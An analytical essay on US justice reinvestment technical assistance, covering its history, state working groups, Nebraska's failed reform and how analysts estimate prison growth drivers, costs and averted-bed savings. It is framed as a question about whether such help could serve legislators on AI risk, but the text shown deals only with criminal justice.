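# Justice reinvestment technical assistance as a nonpartisan source of policy expertise, and whether it could serve legislators on AI risk

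## What justice reinvestment is and who runs it

Justice reinvestment is a US approach to criminal justice in which a state spends less on prisons and puts part of the savings into preventing crime. Charities, and later the federal government, have paid outside analysts to help most states try it, and the analysts work within a temporary group of legislators, judges and officials from both parties. The questions here are whether both parties can trust analysts who work that way, and whether someone could offer legislators the same help on AI risk, meaning possible large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

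### Prisons, probation and parole

The US prison population grew from about 200,000 in the early 1970s to 1.3 million in 2003 and about 1.6 million around 2007, when it began a slow decline, according to *Justice Reinvestment*, a research review by Sabol and Baumann (2019). The states hold most of these prisoners and the federal government holds the rest. *Prison Count 2010* (Pew Center on the States, 2010) reports that the states had about 1.4 million prisoners in January 2010, slightly fewer than at the end of 2008, and that this was the first yearly fall since 1972.

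Most people serving a sentence or under court control are not in prison. Austin, Cadora and colleagues (2013), in *Ending Mass Incarceration*, counted nearly 7 million people under such control in 2011, up from 1.8 million in 1980, while the US population grew by 37 percent. About 4 million of them were on probation, which is court-ordered supervision in the community, usually in place of prison. Another 850,000 were on parole, which is supervision after release from prison. Both come with rules, such as keeping appointments with an officer, passing drug tests and obeying a curfew. Breaking one of these rules without committing a new crime is a technical violation, for which a judge or parole board can revoke the person's release and send them to prison.

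Sabol and Baumann note that violations of probation and parole were among the causes of prison growth that states in the federal programme reported most often. Analysts in this field call any measurable cause of prison growth a driver.

State legislatures pay for state prisons out of the general budget. State spending on corrections rose from $12 billion in 1988 to $65.9 billion in 2020, according to the CSG Justice Center (2021), the criminal justice arm of the Council of State Governments. But local police make most arrests, and local prosecutors decide whom to charge. A county that sets up its own alternative to prison must pay for it, while sending the same person to a state prison costs the county nothing. Austin and colleagues call this a state subsidy for imprisonment.

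Most prison costs, such as staff, buildings and debt, are fixed. Emptying a few beds in each prison therefore saves much less than the average cost per prisoner would suggest, and large savings come only when a state closes a prison or decides not to build one. Sabol and Baumann cite several scholars who think, for this reason, that reformers overstated the savings.

### The 2003 proposal

Susan Tucker and Eric Cadora ran a programme on life after prison at the Open Society Institute, the foundation that George Soros chaired. Their *Justice Reinvestment*, published in November 2003, started from maps rather than sentencing law. A large share of each state's prisoners came from a few city neighbourhoods, and in parts of Brooklyn, imprisoning the residents of a single block cost more than $1 million a year. Imprisoning 387 people from The Hill, a neighbourhood of New Haven, Connecticut, cost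 $20 million a year, or roughly $52,000 each. Tucker and Cadora asked whether an official with $20 million a year to make The Hill safer would spend all of it on prison.

They thought the answer was plainly no, and cost was not their only argument. Nearly all prisoners come home. The criminologists Todd Clear and Dina Rose had argued that when many residents of a neighbourhood go to prison and return, the ties that keep informal order there weaken, so very high rates of imprisonment can make a place less safe. If that is right, some prison spending was increasing crime.

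Under the proposal, a state would identify unproductive spending in its corrections budget, protect part of that money from other uses, and spend it on schools, health care, housing and jobs in the neighbourhoods that the most prisoners came from. Tucker and Cadora also wanted to reverse the county subsidy by letting local governments claim the money that the state would have spent on imprisoning their residents and use it for drug treatment, job training or preschools. The state would bill local governments for anyone they still sent to prison.

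Justice reinvestment had a small precedent in Oregon. In 1997 the state let Deschutes County keep young offenders in local programmes, gave it the roughly $50,000 a year that the state would have spent on locking up each one, and charged it for any it sent to state institutions. Tucker and Cadora report that the number of the county's young people in state institutions fell by 72 percent within a year. That is a large drop, but it comes from one county and covers only juveniles, and they give no comparison with similar counties.

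The obvious weak point was the money. Sabol and Baumann report a 2011 estimate by Kleiman that halving the prison population, after paying for the extra treatment and supervision required, would free about $10 billion of the $50 billion that states then spent. That is about half of one percent of all state spending, too little to rebuild many neighbourhoods. Legislatures also don't have to reinvest the savings. They appropriate money each budget cycle, so if prisons need less, they can spend the difference on roads. Tucker and Cadora had seen this problem, which is why their plan set the money aside, and they pointed to Connecticut, which had just earmarked $7.5 million for New Haven. But they had no reason why other legislatures would do the same year after year.

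### From five states to an act of Congress

Open Society paid for the first attempts to make the idea state policy. The JFA Institute, a research firm, and the Council of State Governments led the work. Connecticut passed the first law in 2004, followed by Kansas and Texas in 2007 and Rhode Island and Arizona in 2008. According to Austin and colleagues, several of whom took part in this early work, its backers deliberately chose easy changes. They wanted fewer returns to prison for technical violations, parole hearings held as soon as a prisoner became eligible, and time off for good behaviour. They hoped these would win votes from both parties and open the way to bigger changes in sentencing later.

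The neighbourhood half of the plan went badly from the start. Texas put several million dollars into nurse visits to low-income families, and Connecticut eventually paid for transitional housing for people leaving prison. Kansas legislators proposed a pilot to revive parts of Wichita, then dropped it when the 2008 financial crisis hit the corrections budget. Sabol and Baumann conclude that none of the early efforts led to sustained investment.

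Meanwhile, the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large public charity, set up its Public Safety Performance Project in 2005, as states were coming out of a recession that had forced deep cuts. In its account of an outside review it commissioned, Pew describes a plan to shift the debate from "tough" and "soft" on crime to what states got for their money. Pew published research for a general audience, enlisted conservative groups and business leaders, and paid for analysts to work with state officials.

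The Texas case became well known outside the state. In 2007, Texas officials expected to need 17,000 more prison beds by 2012, at a cost of $2 billion. The legislature refused to build them and instead paid for treatment and alternatives to prison. *Reforming Sentencing and Corrections Policy* (Harvell, Welsh-Loveman and colleagues, 2016) reports that, as an early result, Texas averted $523 million in prison costs in 2008 and reinvested $241 million. An averted cost is the difference between what a state expected to spend without the reform and what it expects to spend with it, so the $523 million depends on how accurate the forecast of 17,000 beds was. That figure also came from the CSG Justice Center, which had advised the state.

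In its annual spending act for fiscal year 2010, Congress gave $10 million to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a grant-making office in the US Department of Justice, for "comprehensive criminal justice reform and recidivism reduction efforts by the States" (recidivism is the return to crime or to prison after release). This began the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, or JRI. Two bills introduced in the same Congress would have set up a JRI grant programme through separate legislation, but neither reached a floor vote.

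### Who does the work and who pays

The Bureau ran JRI jointly with Pew. Sabol and Baumann call this kind of public–private partnership rare, if not unique, within the Justice Department. States request help, which the field calls technical assistance. It consists of data analysts, policy staff and people to run meetings, all free to the state.

The organisations that supply these people are the providers. The largest is the CSG Justice Center. It has unusual standing with legislators because their states already belong to its parent, the Council of State Governments, an association of state governments. The Justice Center says that more than 30 states have worked with it on JRI. The other main provider today is the Crime and Justice Institute, part of the nonprofit Community Resources for Justice. In the early years, the Vera Institute of Justice, a nonprofit research and reform group, was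 also a provider, and Pew's own staff advised some states directly.

The first federal grants show how the Bureau divided the work. A list from the Bureau of Justice Assistance (2010) includes four awards of about $2.25 million each, among them one to help state governments, one for local and tribal governments and one to Vera. A fifth award, of $872,899, was for a body to oversee the effort and assess its outcomes. The five awards total almost $9.9 million, nearly all of what Congress had provided.

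JRI helps states in two phases. Phase I covers data analysis and policy proposals, and usually lasts one to two years. Phase II helps the state carry out the resulting law. According to Harvell and colleagues, Pew paid for its own Phase I work and split the cost of other providers' Phase I work with the Bureau of Justice Assistance. The Bureau alone paid for Phase II, including up to $500,000 for each state's implementation. Pew ended its state work on adult prisons in March 2020, but the Bureau's *Justice Reinvestment Initiative (JRI)* page, last changed in November 2023, still lists it as a supporter, along with the philanthropy Arnold Ventures.

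The Urban Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Washington, was chosen to oversee and assess JRI. Its researchers, including Harvell and colleagues, produced most of the national figures on the programme. Urban was supposed to guide the providers, review their advice on which states were ready for help, and then measure whether the programme worked. Sabol and Baumann call these roles potentially conflicting, and note that the Bureau's agreement with Urban let the Bureau review and approve Urban's activities. The providers also commented on the 2016 report before it was published. Harvell and colleagues disclose those comments and the Bureau's grant, and state that funders do not determine Urban's findings. Urban was therefore assessing a partnership it belonged to, though this does not make its figures wrong.

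### From neighbourhoods to state agencies

Tucker and Cadora wanted the savings to go to the neighbourhoods that prisoners came from, but that aim had changed by the time the federal programme was running. Under JRI, most of the savings went to state justice agencies, especially those that run probation and parole, so that they could supervise and treat people better and send fewer back to prison.

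The Council of State Governments' descriptions of its method reflect the change. Austin and colleagues quote an early version whose third step was to "quantify savings and reinvest in select high-stakes communities". By 2012 the equivalent step was to "adopt new policies and put reinvestment strategies into place", with no mention of where the money should go.

Sabol and Baumann offer two explanations, and I find no reason in their account to prefer one over the other.

 

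The White House budget office was pressing agencies to fund programmes with good evidence behind them, and the Justice Department's list of proven programmes included several for supervision and treatment but none for investing in neighbourhoods. The providers knew how to work with state agencies, but one told Brown and colleagues, who interviewed providers for a 2016 book, "we're not community redevelopment experts". Advocates of the original idea, including Tucker and Cadora, regard the shift away from neighbourhood investment as a serious loss.

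JRI's aims have continued to change since then. In February 2026, the CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment Programs* (2026) described JRI as help with crime, recidivism, overdose deaths and staff shortages in jails and prisons, and did not list a smaller prison population among its goals. According to the Center's *2025 in Review* (2025), the same federal programme now also places analysts inside state corrections departments, with six analysts working in seven departments in 2025. The Center also faced federal funding cuts that year.

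### Why the number of states varies

Published counts of the states involved vary with the period and definition used, and the highest recent count is 44. Austin and colleagues counted about 27 in 2013, including states such as Connecticut and Texas that had started before the federal programme existed. Of those 27, 18 had passed laws. Harvell and colleagues count the 28 states that formally entered the federal initiative between 2010 and 2016, 24 of which went on to enact a package of reforms. California is not included, although its 2011 law used the term "justice reinvestment", because it acted on its own after the Supreme Court ordered it to shrink its prison population.

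Pew counts the states that have changed their policies through justice reinvestment since 2007, three years before federal funding began. Its total rose between *31 States Reform Criminal Justice Policies Through Justice Reinvestment* (2016) and *35 States Reform Criminal Justice Policies Through Justice Reinvestment* (2018). A review that Pew commissioned after leaving the field in 2020 counted 36 states and classed the reforms in 29 of them as comprehensive.

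The figure of 44 comes from the CSG Justice Center's *New Analysis Shows Major Reductions in Crime and Recidivism* and counts every state that had "participated" at any time up to 2023. The accompanying year-by-year list of states that enacted changes from 2007 onward names only 37 states. Texas is missing, although the Justice Center elsewhere credits the state with helping to bring about the federal programme. Michigan is listed under 2014, but Harvell and colleagues put it among the four states that passed no comprehensive law. Counting 44 states as participants also leaves only six to compare them with.

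## How a state asks for help and forms a working group

In October 2016 a committee of Wisconsin legislators was looking for ways to keep former prisoners from returning to prison. The CSG Justice Center gave them a handout on how a state gets the Center's help. State leaders first say they are interested, and the Center's staff hold orientation meetings with them. The leaders then send a formal letter to the Bureau of Justice Assistance and Pew, which decide whether to accept the state.

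### Before the letter

The first contact is informal. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's December 2013 *Guidance for States Requesting Assistance Through the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, Phase I* allowed any elected or appointed state official to begin by emailing or phoning the Urban Institute. According to the Wisconsin handout, leaders talk to the Center's own staff.

At the orientation meetings, the staff explain the work to people from the governor's office, the legislature, the courts and the corrections department, and ask what the state wants from it. In Idaho, legislative leaders called the main state officials to a single meeting, where the Center's staff described what other states had done. The staff also use this stage to find out whether the state can supply usable records. According to the Center, the states that benefit most can provide data on arrests, criminal history,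 sentencing, jail, prison, supervision, parole, and mental illness and addiction.

The provider also assesses the state's politics. *The Justice Reinvestment Initiative*, a guide for states (Harvell, Marcellin and colleagues, 2021), describes a readiness assessment that covers the state's criminal justice trends, the changes it is already considering and the obstacles to passing them. The guide suggests that leaders consider whether their state's politics favour new laws or rules on the subject. It also advises against applying over a problem that one agency could fix alone, such as how to distribute probation caseloads.

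A provider could advise a state it found unready not to apply, and the Bureau accepted letters only from states it had invited to submit them. Weak candidates were therefore likely to drop out before anyone had to reject them. This saved effort, but it also means that JRI mostly worked in states where reform already had a fair chance, which makes its results harder to judge.

A steering committee of the Bureau, Pew and the providers reviewed the letters, and the Bureau could accept only some of the states. For states that the CSG Justice Center had assessed, the committee also had the Center's memo on their readiness. Harvell and colleagues add that the provider that led the assessment was usually chosen to assist the state, which gave it some reason to find the state ready. However, a failed project would waste the provider's time and hurt its reputation, and the funders made the final decision.

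### What the leaders sign

According to the handout for Wisconsin's legislators, the letter had to show support from both parties and all three branches of government. The signers had to include the governor, the chief justice, the Senate president, the speaker of the House and the head of the corrections department.

Those five signatures come from all three branches, but not necessarily from both parties. In Wisconsin in 2016, Republicans held the governorship and both chambers, and the governor appoints the head of corrections. The Bureau of Justice Assistance partly addressed this by listing the minority leaders of both chambers as optional signers, especially where the main signers had not shown support from both parties. The letter also had to describe bipartisan support, so the funders could turn down a one-party request, but they had to decide how much support from the minority party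 was enough.

The letter could run to ten pages. In it, the leaders explained what they wanted and promised to appoint a working group of senior policymakers, give priority to the provider's data requests, and lend staff. I suspect the promise about data mattered most in practice, because the analysts need records that several agencies hold, and a corrections director who has signed the letter will find it awkward to refuse.

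Minnesota's letter, from the Office of Governor Tim Walz (2021), suggests that its signers had to concede little. They included two Democrats, Walz and House Speaker Melissa Hortman, and two Republicans, Senate Majority Leader Paul Gazelka and Senate finance committee chair Julie Rosen. The chief justice and the president of the state's association of counties also signed, but the head of corrections did not.

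They wrote that prisons, county supervision and help for people leaving prison cost well over $600 million a year, and that Minnesota had never fully assessed how it allocated this money. They asked for a review of all state spending on corrections and public safety, including the formula for funding prisons and how money is divided among the three systems that supervise people in the community. They did not promise shorter sentences or fewer prisoners.

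Leaders of either party could sign that. Harvell and colleagues think the letter helps set JRI apart from other reform efforts, because all three branches publicly commit to specific goals and a timetable. I think the letter is valuable mainly because the leaders agree on the problem, and on who should study it, before anyone knows whose policies will look bad. A governor who later attacks the analysts is attacking people he or she invited. But the signers have agreed only to a study, and they can still reject its results.

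The letter also makes the state the client, because the state's own leaders ask for the provider's help and choose the subject. They can point to this if a legislator suspects a foundation or the federal government of pushing its own plan. A written request also matters under the tax rules that limit lobbying by charities. The Bureau and Pew still pay for the help, however, and Pew was not neutral. Its own research disputed the idea that locking up more people for longer made the public safer.

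### Wisconsin's missing request

Wisconsin had already been through the process once, after its Democratic governor and Senate president, its chief justice and the Republican speaker of its lower house asked for the CSG Justice Center's help in 2008. According to Pew's *Public Safety in Wisconsin* (2013), the state expected its prison population to grow from 22,500 to 28,019 by 2019, at a cost of $2.5 billion. The Wisconsin Legislative Council (2009) lists six meetings of the committee that oversaw the work, all between January 12 and May 15, 2009. The CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment in Wisconsin* describes how the legislature put several of the resulting policies into its budget bill that year.

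The second attempt seems to have gone no further than a letter urging state leaders to request help. Hamilton Consulting, a Wisconsin lobbying firm, reported that the committee that received the handout decided on October 19, 2016 to seek the Center's help again. The committee could not make the request itself, because it had to come from the leaders of the three branches. The Wisconsin Joint Legislative Council's *Council of State Governments Justice Reinvestment Initiative* includes the committee's recommendation that its Republican chair and vice-chair write to those leaders and urge them to make the request.

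Eight months later, according to WisPolitics' *Sen. Taylor* (2017), Democrats on the legislature's finance committee moved to require the governor, the Supreme Court and the legislature to make the request, so the leaders had probably not sent one by then. Senator Lena Taylor, who offered the motion with them, blamed the Republican governor, Scott Walker, for not making justice reinvestment a priority. She was his political opponent, so her claim is weak evidence of his motives. The Center dates its Wisconsin work to 2008 and 2009.

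Members of both parties wanted the help, but the state did not get it. Because each leader must sign, each has a veto. A governor with no interest in the project can stop it by not signing and need not give a reason.

### Who sits on the group

Once the funders accept a state, its leaders form the working group. Kansas created one by statute in 2012, the executive branch set one up in Arkansas, and Louisiana at first used its existing sentencing commission. In Missouri, according to Pew Center on the States' *Pew Applauds Missouri Leaders for Enacting Public Safety Reforms*, the governor, a Supreme Court judge and the leaders of both chambers appointed the members. Holders of much the same offices sign the letter asking for help, so the people who request the advice also help choose who hears it.

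A legislator, a judge or an executive official chairs most groups. New Hampshire's attorney general chaired one, and Louisiana's corrections secretary chaired the task force formed there in 2016. Its 14 members included five legislators and three judges, one of them the chief justice. The others were the corrections secretary, a sheriff, a district attorney, a public defender, a representative of a charitable foundation, and a minister from the Louisiana Family Forum, a conservative Christian group. Oregon's 2018 committee on mental illness and addiction in the justice system was much larger, with more than 30 members.

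Working groups nearly always need prosecutors as members. Harvell and colleagues warn that policymakers might reject a group's advice on sentencing if no prosecutor had helped to develop it. They say that groups also typically include victims' advocates and people who have been through the justice system, but Louisiana's list names no victims' organisation and describes nobody as a former prisoner. Oregon's group included a recovery mentor, a tribal chairwoman and the director of a Latino youth programme.

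Probation officers and other front-line staff are usually represented only by the heads of their agencies. This is a gap, because they have to carry out the group's recommendations, and the review commissioned by the Pew Charitable Trusts stressed the need to involve them deeply. The neighbourhoods that most prisoners come from, where the 2003 proposal began, usually have one or two community representatives.

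Even the groups with a seat on the working group may not feel bound by what their representative accepts. Harvell and colleagues concede that one or two members can't speak for a whole profession. A district attorney can agree to a change that the state's other district attorneys then oppose.

Most groups meet four to ten times. They use the first meeting to set their goals, the next one to three to review the analysts' findings and hear expert testimony, another one to three to consider possible policies, and one or two more to settle the recommendations. Pew says the group often has only six months to agree. Phase I as a whole takes longer, because it includes gathering and analysing the data.

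The hurry is largely due to the legislative calendar. The Bureau advised states to start six to nine months before their next session, so that the recommendations would be ready when legislators could act on them. But half a dozen meetings give a senator or sheriff with another full-time job little chance to learn how an entire prison system works, so members depend heavily on what the analysts choose to show them.

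### What the staff do between meetings

Most of the work happens between those meetings, and the provider's staff do most of it. They link records from different agencies, read statutes and case files, interview officials, visit prisons and run focus groups. They also plan the meetings and prepare the slides. For its 2018 project in Oregon, the CSG Justice Center visited 22 counties and sought out judges, sheriffs, district attorneys, defence lawyers, county commissioners and local treatment providers, among others. It also consulted several tribes.

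The provider uses these conversations both to gather information and to win support. Harvell and colleagues describe outreach as a chance to hear people's concerns and to "build support for getting proposals through the policymaking phase". An analyst who asks a sheriff what is going wrong in the county jail may therefore also be preparing the sheriff to accept a bill. This is ordinary coalition work, but it makes the provider less detached than the phrase "independent analysis" suggests.

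The staff are still visitors to the state. The Crime and Justice Institute, the provider for Nebraska's 2021 project, is based in Boston. According to notes by Gander on a Bureau website, its staff travelled to Nebraska during October and November to help three subgroups develop policy options. They also went to Lincoln, the state capital, to help the three co-chairs run the working group's last meeting, according to Gander's *Nebraska JRI Criminal Justice Reinvestment Working Group Final Meeting*.

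The technical assistance providers are not members of the working group, and state agencies keep control of the records. But the providers prepare the evidence and help run the discussion and write the report, which gives them more influence than an expert who testifies once. The analysts the CSG Justice Center now places inside corrections departments are closer to being state staff.

### Nebraska, where the group could not agree

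Nebraska's leaders asked for help, formed a working group and received a report, but the process still collapsed. The fullest account is Flatwater Free Press' *Despite overcrowding crisis, prison reform failed. Here’s what went wrong*. The state's prisons held about 5,500 people, 50 percent more than their design capacity. Governor Pete Ricketts, a Republican, wanted to build a new prison for $270 million. Steve Lathrop, the Democrat who chaired the legislature's Judiciary Committee, thought the state couldn't afford to solve overcrowding by building prisons, and proposed justice reinvestment to Ricketts instead.

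Ricketts first called Republican governors who had been through the process and asked them about the Crime and Justice Institute. He, Lathrop and the chief justice then invited the Institute in January 2021, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Political deadlock kills data-driven criminal justice initiative in Nebraska*. Ricketts became a co-chair of the 15-member group. The arrangement seemed close to ideal because both parties and all three branches backed the invitation and a conservative governor took part in person.

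The analysts found that fewer people were entering prison but they were staying longer. Time served for drug offences had risen by 42 percent, and the rate of return to prison was also rising. One subgroup proposed lighter penalties for possessing very small amounts of drugs and an end to some mandatory minimum sentences, which set the shortest prison term a judge may impose. The subgroup went ahead without the support of one member, Don Kleine, the chief prosecutor of the county that includes Omaha.

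At the full group's final meeting, in December, Republican Senator Suzanne Geist joined Kleine in opposing the sentencing changes. Ricketts mostly listened, according to Lathrop. The members set aside those changes and a plan for early parole of elderly prisoners, intending to return to them later, but ran out of time. The report therefore listed 17 options as agreed and four as not agreed.

The group may not have had to split its report this way. Harvell and colleagues define consensus as the support of a majority, and Flatwater Free Press names only two members who spoke against the sentencing changes, so the four options might have counted as consensus. But outvoting the county's chief prosecutor would probably not have persuaded other prosecutors or the governor.

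Lathrop put all 21 options into a bill. Ricketts offered to accept the agreed options, which he pointed out were about 80 percent of the recommendations. Lathrop replied that those options would do little about overcrowding. The Institute projected that the full bill would leave Nebraska with 1,000 fewer prisoners in 2030 than otherwise expected. It projected only 150 fewer under Geist's version, which left out the sentencing changes and some other provisions.

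The gap is large, partly because the agreed ideas were still sketchy. The report called for more drug courts, for example, but the bill added no judges to run them. Lathrop said he had lacked the time and the information from the governor's administration to develop such ideas further. Ricketts doubted the projection altogether.

Police and prosecutors opposed the bill at its hearing, and the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* lists Kleine among the opponents, speaking for the state's county attorneys. The Institute's representative testified in a neutral capacity. Ricketts called the bill soft on crime. The Nebraska Examiner's *Criminal justice reform bill goes down in flames after lengthy debate* reported that opponents blocked it in spring 2022 with a filibuster, which prolongs debate so that a bill needs more than a simple majority to pass.

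The working group's disagreement was one of several causes. Violent crime had risen during the pandemic, 2022 was an election year, and a national conservative group that supports such reforms was asked for help too late in the session to be useful. One case isn't enough to tell which of these mattered most. But the unfinished meeting let Ricketts say he accepted the group's agreed advice while rejecting the part that the analysts expected to have the most effect.

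Although he had issued the invitation himself, by the end he thought the whole model "flawed from the get-go" and had lost faith in the Institute. Geist had liked its staff and found them professional, but wondered whether they had an agenda that influenced how they read the data. Len Engel, the Institute's policy director, answered that they had analysed the state's own records and checked the findings with the agencies that supplied them. Senator Terrell McKinney, who had sat on the sentencing subgroup, told the Panhandle Post (2024) that the data for sentencing reform had been there, "but people didn't trust it".

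## How analysts turn prison records into an agreed diagnosis

The figures that Nebraska's senators argued over came from records that state agencies keep for their own daily work. Courts store charges and sentences, prisons store arrival and release dates, and probation offices store appointments and violations. No agency needs to follow one person from arrest to release, so nobody may be able to tell a legislator how many of last year's new prisoners had failed on probation. The provider's analysts combine the records to answer such questions and to explain why the prison population is growing and how large it may become.

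### Joining the records

The analysts first need permission to use the records. The records name people and often describe addiction or mental illness, so an agency will normally want a written agreement on what it hands over, who may see it and how long the analysts may keep it. The state leaders' promise to give priority to data requests helps, because an agency's lawyers can easily delay a project that has only six months to run.

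According to Harvell and colleagues, the analysts then collect records on individuals from police, courts, prisons, supervision agencies and mental health services, usually for the previous five to ten years. Yearly totals aren't enough because a prison department's annual report gives the number of people who entered and left, but may not show how long burglars stayed or how many of them were already on probation when arrested.

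Joining the records is slow because agencies often have no common number for each person, so the analysts have to match people by name, date of birth and similar details. They can mistake one person for two if a surname is misspelt, or combine the records of two people who share a common name. These errors barely affect the total number of prisoners, but they affect the calculated rate of return to prison, because the analysts can count a return only if they recognise that two prison stays belong to the same person.

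Many of the records are also in poor condition. The CSG Justice Center's *Four Corrections Agencies Selected to Participate in Resident Corrections Analyst Initiative* (2024) says staff in Louisiana pulled figures by hand from an outdated system to report on the work of calculating prisoners' release dates. Wyoming's small research office had to extract, clean and reconcile records from two old databases.

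The analysts therefore take their results back to the agencies before they show them to the working group. Agency staff know things that the data don't show. Texas, for example, changed how it counted prisoners in September 2007, so analysts who compared that year with earlier ones had to adjust the older figures to avoid reporting a change in counting as a change in the prison population. The check also makes it harder for an agency head to dispute the numbers later in public, although it did not save the Nebraska project.

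Harvell and colleagues list several dozen questions for the analysts about crime, arrests, jails, courts, probation, prison and parole, and acknowledge that some states lack the records to answer some of them. Many of the questions also cover whether the figure has changed, since the aim is usually to explain growth.

### Admissions and length of stay

The number of people in prison is roughly the number admitted each year multiplied by the average stay in years. Operations researchers call this Little's law, and it is exact only when admissions and stays are steady.

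A hypothetical state that admits 10,000 people a year for an average of two years will hold about 20,000 prisoners. Suppose 3,000 of the people admitted each year broke the rules of probation or parole and stay for one year. They fill 3,000 beds. The other 7,000 fill the remaining 17,000, so they stay almost two and a half years on average. If the legislature cut the rule-breakers' stay to six months, it would free 1,500 beds.

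The rule-breakers are 30 percent of the people admitted but only 15 percent of the prisoners, because they leave sooner. The state could free the same 1,500 beds by releasing the other 7,000 people about eleven weeks earlier. The data can't show which is better. Most legislators would rather be lenient about a missed appointment than a robbery, and that influences which findings lead to policy.

Changes in length of stay also take time to affect the prison population. If a legislature raises a sentence from five years to ten, the population won't change for the first five years, because the people affected would have been in prison until then anyway. It then grows for another five years. Some of the growth analysts find today may come from laws the legislature passed long ago.

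### Finding the drivers

Analysts look for the drivers of prison growth by breaking down admissions and prison stays into smaller groups. They might separate admissions for new crimes from admissions for breaking supervision rules, compare counties, or separate prisoners who left when they became eligible for parole from those who left later.

Harvell and colleagues report findings from three states. In North Carolina, more than half of prison admissions followed a failure on probation, and three-quarters of those were for technical violations, which therefore accounted for over a third of all admissions. In Maryland, only 37 percent of prisoners received parole, and those who did left an average of nine months after they became eligible. In Utah, 62 percent of the people judges sent to prison had committed nonviolent offences.

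Each finding points to a different remedy. North Carolina could respond to violations with something short of prison, Maryland could release eligible people on time, and Utah could lower some drug penalties. These findings are useful because a legislator who has heard only that the prisons are full doesn't know where to start.

However, a large group doesn't necessarily drive prison growth. People convicted of nonviolent crimes made up 62 percent of Utah's prison admissions, but they would explain growth only if that share, their number or their time in prison had risen. They also usually serve less time than other prisoners, so they would make up less than 62 percent of the prison population on any given day.

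Sabol and Baumann report that people held for violent crimes accounted for almost all the growth in state prison populations nationwide between 2000 and 2016. Their number rose by 95,000, and by 2016 they made up 54 percent of state prisoners. Yet the federal initiative encouraged states to keep prison space for these people. A working group could therefore agree on a correct diagnosis that left out the largest cause of growth.

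### What an empty bed is worth

The analysts also estimate the cost of prison beds. The average cost of a prisoner is the state's total prison spending divided by the number of prisoners. The marginal cost is how much that spending changes with one prisoner more or fewer.

Emptying a prison bed saves only the marginal cost, because the state still pays the fixed costs. Suppose the invented state spends an average of $40,000 a year per prisoner, of which one-fifth, or $8,000, is the marginal cost of things like food and medicine. Freeing 1,500 beds then saves $12 million a year, rather than the $60 million the average cost would suggest.

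The better figure depends on where the empty beds are. If they are scattered across twenty prisons, each has about 75 of them and probably needs as many guards as before. If the state can move prisoners around and close a prison with 1,500 beds, it will stop paying most of the staff there, and the saving will be much closer to $60 million.

The state also has to do something with the people it no longer imprisons. If it spends $4,000 on drug treatment for each of the 3,000 rule-breakers, it will use up the whole $12 million. The policy may still be worthwhile, but it will leave nothing to reinvest elsewhere.

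### The baseline and the savings measured against it

Early on, the working group either adopts an existing forecast of the prison population or works with the provider to make one. This baseline projection covers the next five to ten years and assumes the law stays the same. A typical method starts with current prisoners and their likely release dates, adds the people forecasters expect courts to send each month, and counts how many will still be in prison at each date. The result depends heavily on assumptions about arrests, sentences and parole decisions. The analysts then rerun the forecast with each proposed policy included.

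Harvell and colleagues report that South Carolina, for example, was forecast to have 27,903 prisoners in 2014 without a new law and 26,117 with it, a difference of 1,786. The law was expected to avert $241 million in costs over five years. Even if all 1,786 beds had been empty for the whole period, the averted cost would be about $27,000 per bed per year. This is high for marginal costs alone, so the estimate probably includes the cost of prisons that the state no longer expected to build.

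A state can avert costs in this way while its prison population grows. Suppose the invented state has 20,000 prisoners today and a forecast of 23,000 in five years. It passes a reform, and five years later it has 21,500. It holds 1,500 more people than before and spends more on them, but it can report averting the cost of 1,500 beds. That is a real achievement if the forecast was right. But if the population would have reached only 22,000 without the reform, the law avoided the need for only 500 beds, and the other 1,000 were a forecasting error. Nobody can be certain how many beds the law saved, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

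Austin and colleagues objected to this measure of success, arguing that the initiative had come to aim for slower growth instead of fewer prisoners and risked making the existing scale of imprisonment permanent. In Kansas, which passed its law in 2007, the prison population rose from 8,539 in 2008 to 9,327 in 2011. Austin and Coventry (2014), in *A critical analysis of justice reinvestment in the United States and Australia*, called the American results "equivocal and disappointing" and argued that there are no savings to invest in neighbourhoods unless prisoner numbers fall significantly.

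The objection is partly about goals, and better forecasting would not answer that part. Someone who thinks the country imprisons far too many people will not be satisfied when a state avoids imprisoning even more. The objection is also about measurement, because a baseline that assumes too much growth makes any reform look better. Sabol and Baumann found that most participating states had passed similar reforms before they joined. If the forecasters did not fully allow for those earlier laws, the new law would get credit for their effects.

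The providers' best defence is that they did not always make the forecast themselves. A state's own budget staff have less reason to exaggerate future growth than a provider whose success depends on beating the forecast. Preventing growth is also a real result when a state is about to pay for new prisons, and Harvell and colleagues report that South Carolina had met its projection for averted costs by 2019. But that figure also depends on the baseline, so it doesn't show that the baseline was right.

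### Texas in 2007

Texas is the best case for checking these arguments because the forecast, the budget and the early results are all available. The state spent $2.3 billion on 108,000 new prison beds between 1983 and 1997, but its prisons were full again by 2007. That year, the CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment State Brief* on Texas reproduced the official forecast from the Legislative Budget Board, the legislature's nonpartisan budget office. The Board expected the number of prisoners to grow from 153,849 in 2007 to 168,166 in 2012. The prisons could hold 150,834, so they would be 17,332 beds short by 2012.

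The 17,000 beds combined expected growth of about 14,300 with an existing shortage of about 3,000. People often describe the whole figure as expected growth, as the Justice Center itself did two years later.

State leaders had asked the Justice Center for help in 2006. The two legislators in charge were John Whitmire, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's criminal justice committee, and Jerry Madden, the Republican who chaired the House corrections committee. In January 2007 they held a joint hearing of both chambers, which was rare in Texas, to examine the causes of the growth. The federal programme would not exist for another three years, so there was no formal working group.

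The Justice Center identified three drivers:

- The number of people sent to prison from probation rose by 18 percent between 1997 and 2006, although the number under supervision fell by 3 percent.
- The state had cut treatment programmes in 2003, and by 2006 more than 2,000 people were waiting for a place.
- The parole board was approving fewer people than its own guidelines recommended. If it had followed them, it might have released another 2,252 people in 2005.

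The evidence for all three came from Texas itself. The probation figures were in the prison department's statistical tables, the waiting list was in one of its memos, and the parole finding was in a staff report by the Sunset Advisory Commission, a legislative body that reviews whether state agencies are still needed. The outside analysts combined these facts and explained what they meant for the number of beds. Using these sources made the diagnosis easier to accept, because a sceptical legislator would have had to dispute the state's own documents.

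In May 2007 the legislature paid for about 4,500 new beds in facilities such as treatment centres and halfway houses, and for 5,200 places in treatment programmes. The beds included 1,400 in secure centres where people who broke supervision rules would spend about 60 days instead of returning to prison. The legislature also cut the maximum probation term for drug and property crimes from ten years to five and rewarded counties that punished violations in gradual steps.

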